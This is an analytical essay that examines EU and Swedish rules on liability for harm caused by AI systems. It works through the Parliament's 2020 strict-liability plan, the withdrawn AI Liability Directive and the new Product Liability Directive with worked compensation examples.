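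The same regulation extended the list of banned practices, which partly supports Chamberlain's view that the categories need constant review. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The provider of a system not intended for this purpose breaks the ban only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Whether a provider may sell a general image generator can therefore depend on what it could foresee and what precautions it took, much as in negligence.

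## Who pays for harm: the Parliament's 2020 plan and the law since

Chamberlain turns to the European Parliament's resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* for rules on compensation. The Parliament adopted it on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Because the Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, it asked the European Commission to propose a regulation on liability for AI and attached a draft.

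The draft covered operators, meaning anyone with a degree of control over the risk of running an AI system. The Parliament compared them to car owners. A shopping centre that uses a cleaning robot would be an operator, and so might the company that keeps updating the robot's software and supplying it with data. If both were operators, a victim could claim full compensation from either. The one that paid could then recover part of it from the other, in proportion to their degree of control.

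### Strict liability for listed systems

Article 4 of the draft made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable for the harm those systems caused. Operators could not avoid liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. Force majeure, an extraordinary event outside the operator's control, was a defence, and victims who were partly to blame would receive less. The rule applied only to systems on an official list, and their operators had to have liability insurance.

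Article 5 capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for damage to property or "significant immaterial harm". If a single operation of a system harmed several people, they had to share the maximum.

Suppose that a cleaning robot on the list goes out of control in a shopping centre and injures three people. Their losses come to €3 million, but the cap is €2 million, so each of them receives two-thirds of their loss:

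| Person | Loss | Compensation | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1,200,000 | €800,000 | €400,000 |
| B | €800,000 | €533,333 | €266,667 |
| C | €1,000,000 | €666,667 | €333,333 |

If the robot had injured the three people on separate occasions, each would have been fully compensated, because none of their losses exceeds €2 million. The draft's preamble justifies the low cap by saying that the regulation deals with harm to a single person. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with a rule that makes several people share the money. The preamble does encourage countries to set up special funds for exceptional cases, and the three could still have sued the robot's producer under product liability law if the robot was defective.

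The caps also applied only to listed systems, while national law determined the amount of compensation for all others. If the robot had not been on the list and the shopping centre could not prove that it had been careful, the three victims could have recovered the full €3 million in a country without a cap. Victims of the most dangerous systems would therefore have found it easier to win a case but might have received less money.

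#### How radical was it?

Chamberlain calls the plan "quite radical" because it treats all high-risk AI systems, in advance, as similar to the dangerous activities that justify strict liability. She adds that attitudes to strict liability differ greatly across the EU. But Sweden's rule on dogs also applies strict liability to a whole class in advance. How radical the plan was depends more on how many systems were to be listed, and the Parliament left the list blank. It did describe such technology as "currently still very rare", which suggests that it had a short list in mind.

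Chamberlain seems to have had a longer list in mind. She writes that the Parliament wanted high-risk systems listed in an annex to "the AI regulation", but the annex belonged to the Parliament's own draft, which predates the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The draft's list might have differed considerably from the Act's. The draft defined high risk as a significant potential for an autonomous system to cause harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Its preamble contrasts people who happen to be in a public square with patients who have agreed to surgery. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the AI Act, but it might not have met the Parliament's definition because it affects identifiable people who chose to apply.

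She also notes that this definition resembles the negligence test, which could help in classifying systems. The relevant factors include how serious and how likely the potential harm is, and how people use the system. The preamble adds whether anyone could reasonably avoid the effects, which is close to the question of alternatives in a negligence case. The definition omits the operator's awareness of the danger, as one would expect in a rule that applies even to operators who could not have known about it.

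#### Who would draw up the list?

Chamberlain looks to the AI Act's notified bodies when she asks who should assess the risk. Under the resolution, the European Commission would decide which systems were high-risk, with advice from a committee of national experts and stakeholders, and would review the list at least every six months. Operators and producers would not classify their own systems, which would remove much of the conflict of interest that worries her.

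The Parliament wanted this assessment to start at the same time as the product safety assessment. Chamberlain infers that the assessment could be complicated and time-consuming and that nobody should rush it. But in paragraph 17 of the resolution, the Parliament asks for "a fast-track approach". It wanted to start early to stop a dangerous system from reaching the market unclassified, because the system's operator would then have no duty to insure it.

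Paragraph 21 covered dangerous systems that the European Commission had not yet assessed. If such a system repeatedly caused serious harm, its operator would be strictly liable anyway, and a later decision to list the system would apply retroactively from the first proven incident. This would have partly met Chamberlain's objection to categories fixed in advance, because they could be corrected in light of experience. But the articles of the draft regulation contain no such rule, so the Commission would have had to write it.

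### Presumed fault for everything else

Operators of all other AI systems would be liable only if they were at fault, but Article 8 presumed fault. Chamberlain links this presumption to limited-risk systems and writes that minimal-risk systems would remain subject to "traditional negligence assessments". This misreads the plan, because paragraph 20 applies the presumption to every AI system not on the list. The plan therefore had two levels of liability and did not use the AI Act's lower tiers.

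If an AI-controlled garden sprinkler misjudged the weather and flooded a neighbour's cellar, the neighbour would have to prove under ordinary negligence law that the sprinkler's owner had been careless. Under Article 8, the owner would have to prove one of two things to avoid liability: either that they had chosen a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed every available update, or that the sprinkler had come on without their knowledge despite all reasonable precautions.

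The presumption covered only fault, so the neighbour would still have to prove that the sprinkler caused the flood. The Parliament recognised that proving the cause could be very hard with more obscure systems, but the draft addressed this only by requiring producers to give both sides information.

The negligence test is easier to recognise here than in the definition of high risk. According to the preamble, the care expected of an operator depended on the type of system, the right at stake, the possible damage and its likelihood. Courts also had to allow for the fact that an operator might know little about the algorithms, which again raises the question of awareness. But the preamble also included several presumptions in operators' favour. For example, an operator who bought a certified system would be presumed to have chosen it carefully.

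Under the draft's second level of liability, even a careful operator would have had to pay if a hacker caused the damage and could not be traced or had no money. For victims of hacking, this would have come close to strict liability.

Chamberlain thinks that the presumption would emphasise operators' responsibility and that easier compensation could encourage people to use AI. Encouragement is less certain for a consumer who owns the sprinkler, because the same rule would make them an operator.

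### Insurance

Chamberlain considers it normal for strict liability to come with compulsory insurance, since a right to compensation is worth little if the person who owes it can't pay. Businesses can also insure themselves more easily than individuals can, and they pass on the cost in their prices. She writes that "operators of AI systems" would need insurance, but the Parliament's 2020 draft required it only for systems on the high-risk list. If an AI-controlled sprinkler that wasn't on the list flooded a neighbour's cellar, the neighbour would have depended on whatever insurance the sprinkler's owner had.

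Chamberlain asks how insurers could cover mostly unknown risks, and answers that insuring the unknown "is no novelty". She assumes that many existing policies already deal with AI. The Parliament was less confident. It worried that a lack of past claims would make it hard for insurers to design policies, and that high premiums could hold back research.

Suppose the cleaning robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing injuries worth €2 million. The insurer should then expect to pay €200 a year. If the chance is 1 in 500, it should expect to pay €4,000. The cap in Article 5 limits how much the insurer could lose on one accident, but only experience with such robots can show which probability is closer to the truth. Until then, a cautious insurer will base its premium on the higher one. Insurers do cover new risks, as Chamberlain says, but the cover may be expensive.

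In the resolution, the Parliament rejected a publicly funded EU compensation fund. It also opposed leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market, because operators might choose the cheapest policy over the best one. It asked the European Commission to work with insurers on affordable cover, which Chamberlain takes as a sign that this part of the plan was unfinished.

### Immaterial harm

Immaterial harm is harm that is not physical or financial, such as a violation of privacy or dignity. Chamberlain thinks it could become the most common kind of harm from AI. Swedish law makes compensation for it difficult to claim because victims must find a specific legal basis, which they do not need for economic loss. Someone humiliated by an AI system may therefore receive nothing unless the legislator has provided for that situation. Chamberlain concludes that an EU rule for AI "may well be motivated".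 Her model is Article 82 of the GDPR, which lets people claim for immaterial harm when someone breaks the data protection rules.

The Parliament was more cautious about immaterial harm. It asked the Commission to study national traditions before deciding whether to include it, and its draft covered such harm only if it was significant and led to "a verifiable economic loss". Suppose a shop's facial recognition system mistakes a customer for a known thief, and a guard marches her out in front of her neighbours. She might have a claim under the draft if she loses her job over it, but not if she is only humiliated. Chamberlain quotes this condition but does not discuss how much it excludes.

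The GDPR is more generous to claimants. In May 2023, in the *Österreichische Post* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a claim under Article 82 requires actual damage but that the damage need not reach a minimum level, according to the law firm Houthoff's *Article 82 GDPR* (2024). If the shop broke the GDPR, the customer could therefore claim for the humiliation alone. Chamberlain had wondered whether EU law had any of the established damage thresholds that the Parliament wanted to "align", and Article 82, at least, has none.

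#### Is Article 82 strict liability?

Chamberlain describes Article 82 as similar to the Parliament's presumption of fault, "though based on strict liability". The Court of Justice had not yet ruled on this question when she wrote. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, also read the article as imposing strict liability in May 2023, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). But on 21 December 2023, in case C-667/21, the Court held that liability under Article 82 depends on fault, which courts must presume unless the company responsible for the data proves otherwise.

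Even the Court had been hard to follow on this. A week earlier, in case C-340/21, it had said that a company could avoid liability by proving that its breach did not cause the damage, but had not discussed fault. *One two three fault*, a Conflict of Laws blog post on the judgments, calls the change "subtle yet significant".

Chamberlain's label is therefore wrong as the law now stands, but correcting it strengthens her comparison, because Article 82 and the Parliament's Article 8 both presume fault. Houthoff also reports that compensation under Article 82 serves only to make good the loss, not to deter or punish, and that the amount does not depend on how badly the company behaved. This fits less well with Chamberlain's account of tort law, in which the prospect of paying compensation also encourages people to take care.

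### Did strict liability come?

Chamberlain asks whether the EU will introduce strict liability for high-risk AI systems. As of December 2026, it has no such rule for operators. The European Commission did not adopt the Parliament's plan and instead proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. According to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page on the proposal's history, the directive would have kept fault-based liability but made it easier for victims to prove their cases. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presumed that a system caused the damage unless the defendant showed otherwise.

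The full Parliament never voted on the proposal. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw it, and in May the Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The official notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025. The Commission said it foresaw no agreement, according to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, a post by EAPIL, an association of private international lawyers. On 3 December, the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted by a large majority not to sue the Commission over the withdrawal. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, concluded that this probably ended the proposal for good.

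#### Strict liability for manufacturers

A second proposal from September 2022 did become law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 directive. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage their defective products cause. Pliauskaite (2024) explains in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* that the new rules cover stand-alone software, software used online and AI systems. They apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026.

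The answer to Chamberlain's question is therefore that the EU adopted strict liability, but for manufacturers instead of operators, and for AI in every risk tier. This liability also requires a defect, which the Parliament's draft did not. If a software fault sent the cleaning robot out of control, its manufacturer must compensate the three victims. If the robot was as safe as people could reasonably expect, the manufacturer owes them nothing, and a claim against the shopping centre would need another basis, such as negligence. The Parliament's draft would have made the shopping centre pay in both cases.

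Under Sweden's version of the rules, set out in the government's August draft *En ny produktansvarslag* (Regeringen, 2026), courts judge a product's safety by factors such as its foreseeable use, the safety rules that apply to it and its ability to keep learning after sale. If the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance through software updates, the court considers how safe it was when that control ended or when the damage occurred, whichever came first. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence may matter a great deal for AI, since unexpected behaviour is one of the main reasons for wanting strict liability.

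The draft also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant refuses to hand over evidence the court has ordered, if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it does not meet a safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if it is likely but especially difficult to prove fully. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions. Product liability law thus gives victims some of the help proposed in the AI Liability Directive, but not against a business that merely uses the product.

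The AI Act's tiers may still affect these cases indirectly. If courts treat the requirements for high-risk systems as product safety rules, which seems likely, they could presume that a product is defective when its manufacturer breaks one of them.

#### Sweden's late start

The August draft was due to take effect on 9 December 2026, but the Swedish government submitted its bill to parliament only on 15 October. The parliament's committee on civil affairs backed the bill on 19 November, with a new starting date of 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). The full parliament scheduled its vote for 25 November. The Netherlands kept the EU's date of 9 December, according to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *More parties liable for defective products*.

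The delay could matter for a few products. Under the August draft, anything that reached the market before the new act took effect remains under the 1992 act, which does not cover stand-alone software. If the final act keeps this rule and an app that went on sale in Sweden in mid-December destroys someone's files, that person may have no claim under either act. The directive would be of little help, because people generally cannot sue private companies directly under an EU directive.

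#### What remains without compensation

The Swedish draft covers personal injury, including psychological injury, and damage to property that the owner did not use solely for work. It also covers economic loss when a defective product destroys or corrupts personal data. The ordinary Swedish rules on damages determine how much an injured person receives for immaterial losses such as pain and suffering.

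The rule for data is narrower and covers only economic loss. If a faulty app deletes the only photographs of someone's late mother, the owner can't claim compensation for grief. Lund University asked the Swedish government to allow compensation for immaterial harm when nobody can restore the data. The government refused because Swedish law has no such right in comparable situations and it saw no reason to go further than the directive requires.

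Discrimination and violations of privacy are not on the list. Suppose a defective ranking tool rejects a qualified woman for a job because of her sex. The draft gives her no claim for the insult or the lost wages unless the experience causes a psychological injury. She would need to show that somebody had broken another law, such as the GDPR or the law against discrimination. Under the Parliament's plan, the employer would have counted as the tool's operator. If a court accepted the rejection as significant immaterial harm, the employer would have had to compensate her unless it could prove that it had been careful.
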